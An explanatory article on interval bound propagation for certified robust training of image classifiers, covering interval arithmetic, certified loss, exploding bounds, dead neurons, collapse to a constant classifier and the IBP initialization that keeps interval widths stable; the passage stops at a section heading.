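# Stabilizing interval bound propagation training with initialization, batch normalization, warm-up and radius schedules

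## Training a network on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes a range of inputs to a neural network and computes a range that must contain every possible output. Certified training uses these output ranges to adjust the network's weights until the ranges prove that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. Mirman and colleagues first trained networks on interval bounds in 2018. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that the method could outperform far more elaborate ones, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places it at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. IBP is simple and takes little compute, but training is hard to start because a network trained at full strength from ordinary initial weights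 tends to diverge or settle into a useless solution.

### Attacks and proofs

The usual setting is image classification. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make the classifier err. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any single input value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value move independently up or down by up to eight of its 255 steps. The allowed images therefore fill a box around the original, and a classifier is robust at that image if it gives the right class everywhere in the box.

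One way to test this is to attack the network. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and moves back to the box whenever a step leaves it. If the attack fails, points it never visited may still be misclassified. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a small convolutional network and a handwritten eight, at radius 0.1. After 200 PGD iterations with 10 random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two.

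A proof has to cover the whole box, and exact proofs take a lot of computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Networks trained only to withstand attacks are especially hard to verify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained one on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at radius 2/255. Strong attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images, yet the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Many of those images may well be safe, but proving it takes too long. Certified training aims to produce networks for which the proof is easy.

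### The interval rules

IBP needs only two rules. An affine layer, which may be fully connected or convolutional, computes Wx + b from its input x. If the inputs lie in a box with centre c and half-width r, the outputs lie in a box with

- centre Wc + b
- half-width |W|r, where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

The absolute values appear because an output changes most when each input is at the end of its interval that makes all the inputs push the output in the same direction. Their contributions then add up regardless of the signs of the weights.

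The ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. A ReLU neuron is *active* if its input interval is non-negative, in which case it passes the interval through unchanged. It is *inactive* if the interval is non-positive, in which case it outputs zero. It is *unstable* if the interval spans zero. The interval width Δ is the upper bound minus the lower bound, or twice the half-width.

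Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. The hidden neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ before applying ReLU. The score for A is ReLU(h₁), and the score for B is ReLU(h₂) + 0.1. The input image is (0.6, 0.4), and its true class is A. Both rows of |W|, the absolute values of the hidden layer's weights, are (1, 1), so at radius 0.2 the intervals for h₁ and h₂ each have half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

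| Quantity | Unperturbed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Score A | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Score B | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Lowest A minus highest B | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

At radius 0.1, the lowest possible score A exceeds the highest possible score B, which proves that the network is robust at that radius. At radius 0.2 the proof fails, although the network is still robust, since A always exceeds B by at least 0.3. The interval calculation misses this because it treats the two scores as unrelated. It compares the minimum of A, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.4, with the maximum of B, which occurs only when x₁ is 0.8, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

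Each later layer starts from a box that is already too large, so the bounds get looser with depth. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) shows a similar small network in which the wrong class always trails by at least 0.3, but the IBP bounds allow it to lead by up to 0.6.

The bounds are loose, but computing them takes only about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues timed training for a small network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Each epoch (one pass over the training images) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, which runs PGD at every step. An earlier certified method with tighter bounds took two minutes per epoch.

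### From bounds to a certified loss

A classifier's logits are its raw scores, one per class. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)), where yₜ is the logit of the true class and the sum runs over all the other classes i. Robust training aims to minimize the largest value this loss takes anywhere in the box, but computing that value exactly is impractical. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at the worst point an attack has found, which is at most the true maximum.

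IBP training instead minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, called the certified loss. It computes this by setting the true class's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound, then applying the same loss formula. No image in the box can have a higher loss, because its logits must stay within those bounds. In the example at radius 0.2, the clean loss is ln(1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.40, the true worst-case loss is about 0.55, and the certified loss is about 0.74.

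In practice, gradient descent lowers the certified loss both by separating the classes and by shrinking the intervals. Gowal and colleagues tracked the output box of a toy network and saw it start very loose and tighten during training. Such crude bounds are useful only because the network adapts to them. Training on tighter bounds has mostly given worse results, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to harder optimization problems.

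Gowal and colleagues added two refinements. The first skips the interval step for the last linear layer and bounds the differences between logits directly from the layer before, so anything two logits share cancels instead of being counted twice. In the example above the logits share nothing, so the answer would not change. The second refinement trains on a weighted sum, κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss, where κ (kappa) sets the weight on the loss for unperturbed images.

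Many newer methods combine the certified loss with an adversarial one. SABR runs interval propagation on a smaller box around a point that an attack has found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two losses. Both still rely on interval bounds during training.

### Two accuracies and the role of the verifier

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves the classification correct under every allowed perturbation. Many papers report verified error instead, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.

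Certified accuracy, unlike clean accuracy, depends on the verifier as well as the network. An *incomplete* verifier, such as IBP itself, is fast but sometimes fails to certify a safe image. CROWN, a tighter incomplete method, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of a box. A *complete* verifier splits the problem into cases, typically by fixing unstable neurons to one side of zero or the other. It would settle every image given unlimited time, but in practice it runs under a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed their exact solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a faster relaxation and counted any image still undecided as a failure. Kaulen and colleagues ran the complete verifier αβ-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image, or 300 on MNIST.

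How much the choice of verifier matters depends on the network and the radius. The table compares the two kinds of verifier on networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP and on MTL-IBP networks from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2023). The incomplete-verifier figures for MTL-IBP are the ones Kaulen and colleagues list.

| Training method | Test setting | Certified accuracy, incomplete verifier | Certified accuracy, complete verifier |
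|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 35.44% |

On CIFAR-10, a better verifier raises MTL-IBP's certified accuracy by almost twelve points at the small radius (2/255) and by less than one at the large radius, without any change to the network. A comparison between two training methods at 2/255 therefore means little unless both were evaluated with the same kind of verifier and a similar time limit. The exact limit seems to matter less. Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and found the same set of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

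If an attack can make the network misclassify an image, that image cannot be certified, so the true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the IBP network in *CTBENCH* at 2/255, these are 55.99% and 56.10%, which leaves only 0.11% of images undecided.

### The standard network and the standard tests

Most of the comparisons use one architecture, CNN-7, which has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It is essentially the largest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with batch normalization added. Batch normalization rescales each layer's values using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) put batch normalization after every layer except the last, and later authors kept that version.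 The sizes below are for CIFAR-10.

| Layer | Filters or neurons | Stride | Inputs to each neuron | Output size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 64 | 1 | 27 | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 | 1 | 576 | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| Convolution 3 | 128 | 2 | 576 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Convolution 4 | 128 | 1 | 1,152 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Convolution 5 | 128 | 1 | 1,152 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Fully connected | 512 | – | 32,768 | 512 |
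| Output | 10 | – | 512 | 10 |

All the filters are 3 × 3 with a padding of 1, and a ReLU follows every layer but the output. On TinyImageNet, whose images are twice as wide and high, De Palma and colleagues give the fifth convolution a stride of 2. The most important column is the number of inputs per neuron, because the half-width rule adds up one term for each input, and each neuron in the first fully connected layer has 32,768 inputs.

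Most of the results are on three datasets. MNIST has 28 × 28 greyscale digits in 10 classes, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 colour photographs, also in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 colour photographs in 200 classes, with 100,000 for training and 10,000 for evaluation. The next table shows roughly how hard each test is. The figures are for CNN-7 and come from *CTBENCH*, which used a complete verifier. The exceptions are the figures for IBP at radius 0.4, which are averages from Shi and colleagues, who used only IBP's own bounds.

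| Test setting | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, IBP training | Certified accuracy, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 99.50% | 97.67% | 88.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 26.77% | 19.82% |

Training for the guarantee lowers clean accuracy only slightly on MNIST but by nearly half on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where robustness can still be proved for only about a third of the images. The training radius can differ from the test radius. For the MNIST test at 0.3, Shi and colleagues train at 0.4 to reduce overfitting.

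### Three phases, and a word with two meanings

A training run has up to three phases. During *warm-up* the radius is zero, so every interval is a single point and the certified loss equals the ordinary loss. During *ramp-up* the radius increases from zero to its final value, where it stays for the remaining epochs, the *full-radius phase*. Shi and colleagues write a schedule as the number of epochs in each phase, so 1+80+79 means one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full radius. Their MNIST schedule, 0+20+50, has no warm-up.

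Authors use the terms "warm-up" and "ramp-up" differently. The "short warmup" in the title of Shi and colleagues' paper covers the first two phases together, and nearly all of it is ramp-up. *CTBENCH* uses "warmup" for the epochs in which the radius rises. Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues distinguish the two terms, and from here on warm-up means only the epochs at radius zero. The difference matters when copying settings from one paper to another, because a "warmup" of 80 epochs could mean 80 epochs of a rising radius or 80 epochs of ordinary training at radius zero.

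## How interval training fails

Ramp-up exists because IBP training usually fails without it. Gowal and colleagues tried to train networks of three sizes on MNIST at radius 0.4 without raising the radius gradually. None of them learned. The best accuracy was 11.35%, which a network can get by answering "one" every time, because 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are ones. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on interval bounds alone frequently diverges, and attributes this to loose bounds at the start of training.

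Shi and colleagues traced the failures of interval training to two problems. With ordinary initial weights, the intervals get many times wider at each layer, until the bounds on the logits are useless. Training can narrow the intervals again by switching neurons off, but it may switch off so many that the network gives nearly the same answer for every image.

### Why intervals widen from layer to layer

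*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the widening with a layer that rotates a square by 45 degrees. The rotation stretches nothing, but IBP has to enclose the tilted square in an upright box √2 times as wide. At a second such layer, IBP rotates this box instead of the square, so the width grows by another factor of √2. After eight layers the true set is the original square again, but the IBP box is 16 times as wide.

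A layer with thousands of inputs does the same thing on a larger scale. Each neuron's value is a sum of n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the sum's typical size grows only like √n. Standard initializations therefore use weights of size about 1/√n, which keeps the values at a similar scale from one layer to the next. An interval's width is also a sum of n terms, but the absolute values in the half-width rule make every term positive, so nothing cancels and the sum grows like n. With weights of size 1/√n, the width grows by a factor of about √n per layer.

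Zhang and colleagues describe IBP training as ordinary training of a second, augmented network. Its inputs are the lowest and highest images in the box, and its outputs are the smallest possible margins between the true class and the others. Standard initial weights keep signals stable in the original network but are badly scaled for the augmented one.

### The difference gain

Shi and colleagues measure the widening by the *difference gain*, the factor by which the average interval width grows from one layer to the next. Let Δ be a neuron's interval width before the ReLU and δ its width after. Assume the initial weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, and the biases are zero.

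1. **The affine layer.** By the half-width rule, a neuron's width is the sum of |W|δ over its n inputs. The new weights are independent of the widths coming in, so the average width is n · E|W| · E(δ), where E stands for the average.
2. **The ReLU.** On average, a ReLU passes on half the width it receives, so E(δ) = ½E(Δ).
3. **Both together.** The average width before the next ReLU is (n/2) · E|W| times the average width before the last one. The difference gain is therefore (n/2) · E|W|.

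The half in the second step comes from symmetry. Reversing the signs of all of a neuron's weights mirrors its interval around zero, and both versions are equally likely. For example, the ReLU cuts the interval from −0.2 to 0.6, which has width 0.8, to a width of 0.6, and cuts its mirror image, −0.6 to 0.2, to a width of 0.2. The average remaining width is 0.4, half the original. The average is also half for intervals that do not span zero, because the ReLU leaves the positive interval unchanged and reduces its negative mirror image to zero width.

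This argument applies only at initialization. Training makes the weights asymmetric, and once most neurons are inactive, much less than half the interval width passes through the activation function.

The first layer is an exception from the start. Its inputs are pixels, which have not gone through a ReLU, so the full width of their intervals reaches the weights. Its growth factor is n · E|W|, twice what the gain formula gives.

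A gain near 1 keeps the interval widths stable, while a gain far above 1 makes them explode and one far below 1 risks making the network's signals vanish. Computing the gain of an initialization requires only the average magnitude of its weights, which is a/2 for a uniform distribution between −a and a, and σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The last column of the table below multiplies the growth factors of CNN-7's first six layers on CIFAR-10, including the doubled factor for the first layer.

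| Initial weights | Average magnitude | Difference gain | Gain with 32,768 inputs | Growth over six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ±1/√n | 0.50/√n | √n/4 = 0.25√n | 45.3 | 300,000 |
| Gaussian, variance 1/n | 0.80/√n | √(n/2π) = 0.40√n | 72.2 | 5 million |
| Kaiming Gaussian, variance 2/n | 1.13/√n | √(n/π) = 0.56√n | 102.1 | 40 million |
| Kaiming uniform, ±√(6/n) | 1.22/√n | √6·√n/4 = 0.61√n | 110.9 | 66 million |

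The uniform distribution in the first row is the default in the deep learning library PyTorch, and Shi and colleagues call it Xavier initialization. They measured the gains of all four initializations over 100 random trials, and the results agree with the table. But their printed formula for Kaiming uniform, √3·√n/4, would give a gain of 78.4 with 32,768 inputs, whereas they measured 110.85, which matches √6·√n/4.

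Gowal and colleagues used orthogonal initialization, in which the rows of a wide weight matrix are perpendicular and have length 1. The squares of the n weights in a row then add to 1, so the average squared weight is 1/n, as in the table's second row. With 32,768 inputs, the measured gain is 72.22, almost the same as in that table row.

None of these initializations gives a gain close to 1 in a large layer. The next section covers one that does, which Shi and colleagues designed for IBP.

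### CNN-7 before the first training step

The next table shows how the average interval width changes through CNN-7 with PyTorch's default weights and no batch normalization. The radius is 8/255, so each pixel's interval has a width of 16/255, or 0.063.

| Layer | Inputs to each neuron | Growth factor | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 0.063 |
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 2.60 | 0.16 |
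| Convolution 2 | 576 | 6.00 | 0.98 |
| Convolution 3 | 576 | 6.00 | 5.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 50 |
| Convolution 5 | 1,152 | 8.49 | 420 |
| Fully connected | 32,768 | 45.25 | 19,000 |
| Output | 512 | 5.66 | 108,000 |

The six gains up to the fully connected layer multiply to about 300,000, or about 150,000 without the correction for the first layer. The fully connected layer alone contributes a factor of 45, almost as much as the first three convolutions combined without the correction. These figures are slightly too high because neurons at the edge of an image receive some of their inputs from the zero padding, which has zero interval width.

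The widths are proportional to the radius, so with these weights the logits' intervals would have an average width of 1 at a radius of about 0.0000003, less than a ten-thousandth of one colour step. A newly initialized network can therefore be trained on interval bounds only at a radius of practically zero.

Shi and colleagues measured the growth in a real training run of CNN-7 with its usual batch normalization. In the first epoch, the intervals at the last layer they tracked were about 12 million times as wide as those at the input. Batch normalization probably explains why this figure is so much higher than 300,000. PyTorch's default weights make the clean values smaller at each layer, and normalization scales them back up, stretching the intervals along with them. The factor fell to about 480,000 by the third epoch and about 150,000 by the fourth, about an 80-fold reduction from the first.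 Shi and colleagues describe a long ramp-up as, in part, a computationally demanding search for better initial weights.

### What such widths do to the loss

The certified loss depends on how far each wrong class's logit could exceed the true class's logit. When the two logits have intervals about 108,000 wide, this possible lead is also about 108,000. Bounding the difference between the logits, as Gowal and colleagues do, reduces it to about 72,000, which is no more useful. For a lead this large, the cross-entropy loss ln(1 + Σ exp(lead)) is almost equal to the largest lead, so the certified loss also starts at about 72,000, whereas a network that gives all ten classes the same score has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The initial loss would overflow in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504.

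The gradient of the loss with respect to each lead is that class's share of the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. These shares never add up to more than 1, so the gradient does not explode at the output. But the random weights make the leads of the nine wrong classes differ by thousands, so the class with the largest lead gets a share of almost exactly 1 and the rest get almost nothing. Almost all of the gradient from each image therefore comes from one wrong class, which is effectively picked at random.

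The gradient grows on its way back through the layers. With zero biases, scaling all the weights in one layer scales the leads by the same factor, so shrinking any single layer's weights by 1% lowers the loss by about 720. Moving from equal scores to perfect classification would lower it by only 2.30. At this stage the gradient therefore pushes almost entirely toward smaller weights rather than toward telling the classes apart.

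Gowal and colleagues train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. This prevents a huge gradient from changing the weights too much in one step, but the step still goes mainly towards smaller interval widths. Mixing in the clean loss also helps little at this point, because a clean loss of about 2 has little influence next to an interval loss of 72,000.

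The failure can look different when training begins with clean images and the radius rises afterwards. Morawiecki and colleagues trained the largest of Gowal and colleagues' architectures on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, with the published schedule. Clean accuracy quickly reached about 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at 0% for over 100 epochs. The schedule takes 150 epochs to reach the full radius, which may explain part of the delay. It cannot explain all of it, because certified accuracy improved steadily under the same schedule when they added a penalty on interval widths.

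Some runs never recover. With the medium-sized network at radius 8/255, Morawiecki and colleagues' version of IBP finished with 81.12% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had reported 27.67% certified accuracy for the same architecture and radius. Such a large gap between two groups' results suggests that small differences in setup could make the method fail.

Morawiecki and colleagues also tracked the widths in the hidden layers. In successful runs the widths settled, even though the loss didn't penalize them directly. On MNIST at radius 0.4, training failed to converge when they raised the radius 2.5 times faster than Gowal and colleagues had, and the hidden widths never settled. Adding the penalty on widths made the same schedule converge. This is better evidence that the widths caused the failure than the failed run alone, where they could have been a side effect.

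Convergence proofs cover only much easier cases. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP training of a randomly initialized two-layer ReLU network reaches zero robust training error with high probability if the radius is small enough and the network wide enough. Interval widths can compound only a little over two layers, so the result does not carry over to CNN-7 at 8/255.

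### Why neurons switch off

An inactive neuron outputs exactly zero, so its interval has no width for the next layer to multiply. Switching a neuron off is therefore the simplest way to stop its interval from growing.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how training can make a proof succeed but also cause a classification error. At radius 0.2, h₂ ranges from −0.2 to 0.6 and the proof fails. If training lowers the bias of h₂ from 0 to −0.6, h₂ ranges from −0.8 to 0, so the ReLU always outputs zero and score B is always 0.1 for this box. The lowest value of score A is still 0.6, so the proof now succeeds, and the certified loss falls from 0.74 to 0.47. However, the network now misclassifies the image (0.6, 0), which belongs to class B. Before the change, this image scored 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, but now it scores only 0.1 for B.

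Under the interval rules, the certified loss also pushes unstable neurons in only one direction. Widening an interval anywhere in the network can widen the output intervals but never narrow them, so it can never lower the certified loss. Gradient descent therefore pushes lower bounds up and upper bounds down. The ReLU replaces an unstable neuron's negative lower bound with zero, so small changes to that bound have no effect, and the loss can only push the upper bound down. An active neuron's lower bound is above zero, so the loss can also push that bound up.

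Exploding bounds and dead neurons are connected because wide intervals nearly always span zero, which makes the neurons unstable. Shi and colleagues note that almost all neurons are unstable at the start of training. At a large radius, the certified loss then pushes nearly every neuron towards inactivity, regardless of the image.

The clean loss can push in the other direction, because it depends on the neuron's actual value rather than on its bounds. This may be one reason mixing the two losses makes training more stable. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 small and medium architectures on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. IBP did not converge reliably on all of them without the clean loss and with a short ramp-up.

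A neuron that is inactive for every image is *dead*. Its output is zero throughout every box, so neither the clean loss nor the certified loss has any gradient with respect to its weights. It can become active again only if earlier layers change enough to move its inputs, so neurons die much more easily than they recover.

Shi and colleagues compared ramp-ups of different lengths and found that shorter ones make the imbalance worse. This is probably because most intervals are narrow at a small radius, so a neuron can be active for some images and inactive for others. Training can then adjust the neuron in either direction, which lets it learn to distinguish between those images. If the radius grows slowly, neurons become unstable a few at a time and the network can adjust. If it grows quickly, many become unstable at once, and lowering their biases narrows the bounds faster than learning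 new features does.

Dead neurons are not always a sign of failure. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that more than 95% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network were unstable, while most of those in an IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 were dead. The paper treats this as a reasonable outcome because dead neurons block perturbations. Their prevalence also helps explain why a tighter verifier adds so little to many IBP-trained networks. For a dead neuron, CROWN's linear bounds are the same as IBP's bounds, so CROWN cannot improve on them.

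Inactive neurons reduce the network's capacity. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the fact that a verifier can delete an inactive neuron from its calculations, along with its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the result. If 90% of the neurons are inactive for an image, the network that classifies the image is in effect a tenth of its nominal size. Gowal and colleagues also found that most weights in the first-layer filters were close to zero, another sign of lost capacity. They concluded that larger models are often preferable but can make the intermediate bounds explode. This follows from the gain formula, because a wider layer gives the next one more inputs. Widening the network to make up for lost neurons therefore makes the initial explosion worse.

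### Collapse to a constant classifier

In the extreme case, the network produces the same output for every image. One fully dead layer is enough to cause this. If all 512 neurons in CNN-7's fully connected layer output zero for every image, the logits equal the output layer's biases. The layers before the dead layer receive no gradient, and training can only adjust those ten biases to match how common each class is.

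The resulting classifier is perfectly robust but useless. Its output intervals have no width, so its clean and certified losses are equal, as are its clean and certified accuracies. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, and both accuracies are 10%. On TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, the loss is ln 200, or about 5.30, and both accuracies are 0.5%. The 11.35% accuracy that Gowal and colleagues saw on MNIST is consistent with the same failure.

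Exploded bounds at the start of training encourage collapse, because collapsing can cut the certified loss from 72,000 to 2.30, a reduction of more than 99.99%, without using any information about the images. The network can collapse through dead neurons or through weights that shrink until every image produces nearly the same logits. With shrunken weights, some gradient survives and the network may recover, whereas a completely dead layer usually means restarting training.

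It is therefore useful to monitor whether weights shrink during training. Zhang and colleagues compared an older certified training method, based on linear relaxations, with their own CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter CROWN bounds early in training. They raised the radius from 0 to 0.3 on MNIST and recorded the size of the second convolutional layer's weights. The weights kept growing under CROWN-IBP but did not grow under the older method, where they began to shrink slightly at a radius of about 0.2, around the time certified accuracy started to fall.

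### Reading the training log

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracies of 0% and 10% point to different problems. A network that predicts the same class for every image gets about 10%, because it is provably right on every image of that class. A network at 0% with good clean accuracy has learned to classify, but its bounds are too loose to certify any of its predictions.

The total loss is harder to interpret. It often rises during a healthy ramp-up because, with the weights fixed, a larger box cannot lower the certified loss. Certified accuracy at the current radius has a similar problem, since it equals clean accuracy when the radius is zero and tends to fall as the radius grows. Measuring it at the final test radius throughout training makes the epochs comparable.

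Bound widths and neuron states are more informative, and both can be calculated from bounds that IBP already computes. Shi and colleagues tracked summary measures of both, including in runs where they did nothing to correct them. Without batch normalization, the imbalance between active and inactive neurons became extremely large in the later epochs, and the bounds were still loose when the ramp-up ended. It is best to record these measures for each layer, because an average over the whole network can hide a single dead layer.

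| Symptom | What to log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Certified loss jumps to the thousands, or overflows, as soon as the radius leaves zero | Average width of each layer divided by that of the layer before | Exploding bounds, from initial weights with a difference gain far above 1 |
| Clean accuracy is good, but certified accuracy stays at 0% | Clean loss and certified loss separately; hidden-layer widths by epoch | Bounds still too loose, so that training improves only the clean loss |
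| Hidden-layer widths keep rising or fluctuating at the full radius | Average width of each layer by epoch | A ramp-up too short for the weights to adapt |
| Clean accuracy falls sharply during ramp-up and does not recover | Shares of active, inactive and unstable neurons in each layer | Too many neurons switching off |
| Both losses settle near the logarithm of the number of classes, and both accuracies near the share of one class | Number of different classes predicted; gradient size in each layer | Collapse to a constant classifier; zero gradients before some layer mean that the layer is dead |
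| Widths shrink, but so do the differences between clean logits | Size of the weights; spread of the clean logits across images | Training is shrinking the network's outputs instead of separating the classes |

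## Choosing the initial weights

Standard initializations come from ordinary training, where interval widths don't matter. PyTorch's default has the lowest difference gain among them, but its gain still reaches 45 in CNN-7's fully connected layer. Shi and colleagues instead choose the size of the weights so that the gain is 1 in every layer, and call this *IBP initialization*.

### Setting the gain to 1

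For neurons with n inputs, the gain (n/2) · E|W| equals 1 when the average magnitude of the weights is 2/n. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ that average is σ√(2/π), which gives

σ = √(2π)/n, or about 2.51/n.

IBP initialization draws each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. In a convolutional layer, n is the filter area times the number of input channels, so 3 × 3 filters over 128 channels give n = 1,152. Over 100 random trials, Shi and colleagues measured gains between 1.00 and 1.01 for all the layer sizes they tested.

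The standard deviation is √(2/n) under Kaiming initialization but proportional to 1/n under IBP initialization, so the ratio between the two is greatest in the largest layers.

| CNN-7 layer | Inputs (n) | Kaiming σ | IBP σ | Kaiming σ ÷ IBP σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 27 | 0.272 | 0.0928 | 2.9 |
| Convolutions 2 and 3 | 576 | 0.0589 | 0.00435 | 13.5 |
| Convolutions 4 and 5 | 1,152 | 0.0417 | 0.00218 | 19.1 |
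| Fully connected | 32,768 | 0.00781 | 0.0000765 | 102.1 |
| Output | 512 | 0.0625 | 0.00490 | 12.8 |

The last column is √(n/π), which is also the gain of Kaiming's Gaussian version.

In CNN-7 without batch normalization, at radius 8/255, the intervals now double in width in the first layer, because its inputs have not gone through a ReLU, and keep that width in later layers. The logits' intervals are about 0.13 wide, compared with 108,000 under the PyTorch default. The certified loss starts at about 2.4, just above the 2.30 of a network that gives every class the same score. The gradient also becomes more useful. Shrinking one layer's weights by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.0008 instead of 720, and the gradient is spread almost equally across the nine wrong classes instead of falling almost entirely on one.

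### Residual connections

The derivation above does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Adding two intervals adds their widths, so if the layer has a gain of 1, the sum is on average twice as wide as the input. This factor of 2 does not depend on n, but it compounds, so eight connections in a row widen the intervals by a factor of 256.

Shi and colleagues correct for this by dividing the weights that follow each residual connection by 2, which has the same effect as halving the sum before later layers use it. In a chain of residual blocks, the next skip connection also uses the sum, so that connection needs the same correction. If only the weights are halved, the skip connection passes on the full interval width and the block adds half that width, so the intervals still grow by a factor of 1.5 per block, or a factor of about 26 over eight blocks.

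### The clean signal shrinks

Small weights shrink both the intervals and the values that the network computes from an unperturbed image. Each layer multiplies the variance of these clean values by (n/2) · Var(W). Kaiming initialization sets this factor to 1. Under IBP initialization, Var(W) is 2π/n², so the factor is π/n. Each layer therefore multiplies the typical size of the clean values by √(π/n), which is about 1/19 for n = 1,152.

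The interval width therefore stays constant while the signal shrinks by a factor of √(n/π). Kaiming initialization keeps the signal constant but widens the intervals by that same factor, so the width relative to the signal grows equally under both.

The next table tracks both through CNN-7, again without batch normalization and at radius 8/255, and assumes a typical pixel value of 0.5. Under Kaiming initialization, the signal stays at about 0.71 throughout the network.

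| Layer | Width, Kaiming | Width, IBP initialization | Signal, IBP initialization | Width ÷ signal, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Convolution 2 | 5.0 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 7.0 |
| Convolution 3 | 67 | 0.13 | 0.0013 | 95 |
| Convolution 4 | 1,300 | 0.13 | 0.000069 | 1,800 |
| Convolution 5 | 25,000 | 0.13 | 0.0000036 | 35,000 |
| Fully connected | 2.5 million | 0.13 | 0.000000035 | 3.6 million |
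| Output | 32 million | 0.13 | 0.000000003 | 46 million |

The last column is the same for both because IBP initialization amounts to drawing Kaiming weights and multiplying each layer by √(π/n). With zero biases, this scales all of a layer's values and bounds by the same factor. At the start of training, the two networks therefore predict the same class for every image, have the same active, inactive and unstable neurons, and certify the same images. They differ only in the size of the loss and its gradients, which matters a great deal for training.

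Shi and colleagues show that the upper and lower bounds keep some variance at any depth, but they acknowledge that the clean signal shrinks. They suggest this may harm the first epochs, when the radius is close to zero and certified training is almost ordinary training. Batch normalization, the subject of the next section, restores the signal but stretches the intervals by the same factor.

The weights may also not stay small for long. Shi and colleagues train with Adam at a learning rate of 0.0005, and Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. In the fully connected layer, that step is more than six times the weights' initial standard deviation. It could therefore raise the layer's gain from 1 to about 8, which is still well below the gain of 45 under the default initialization.

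### Width and precision

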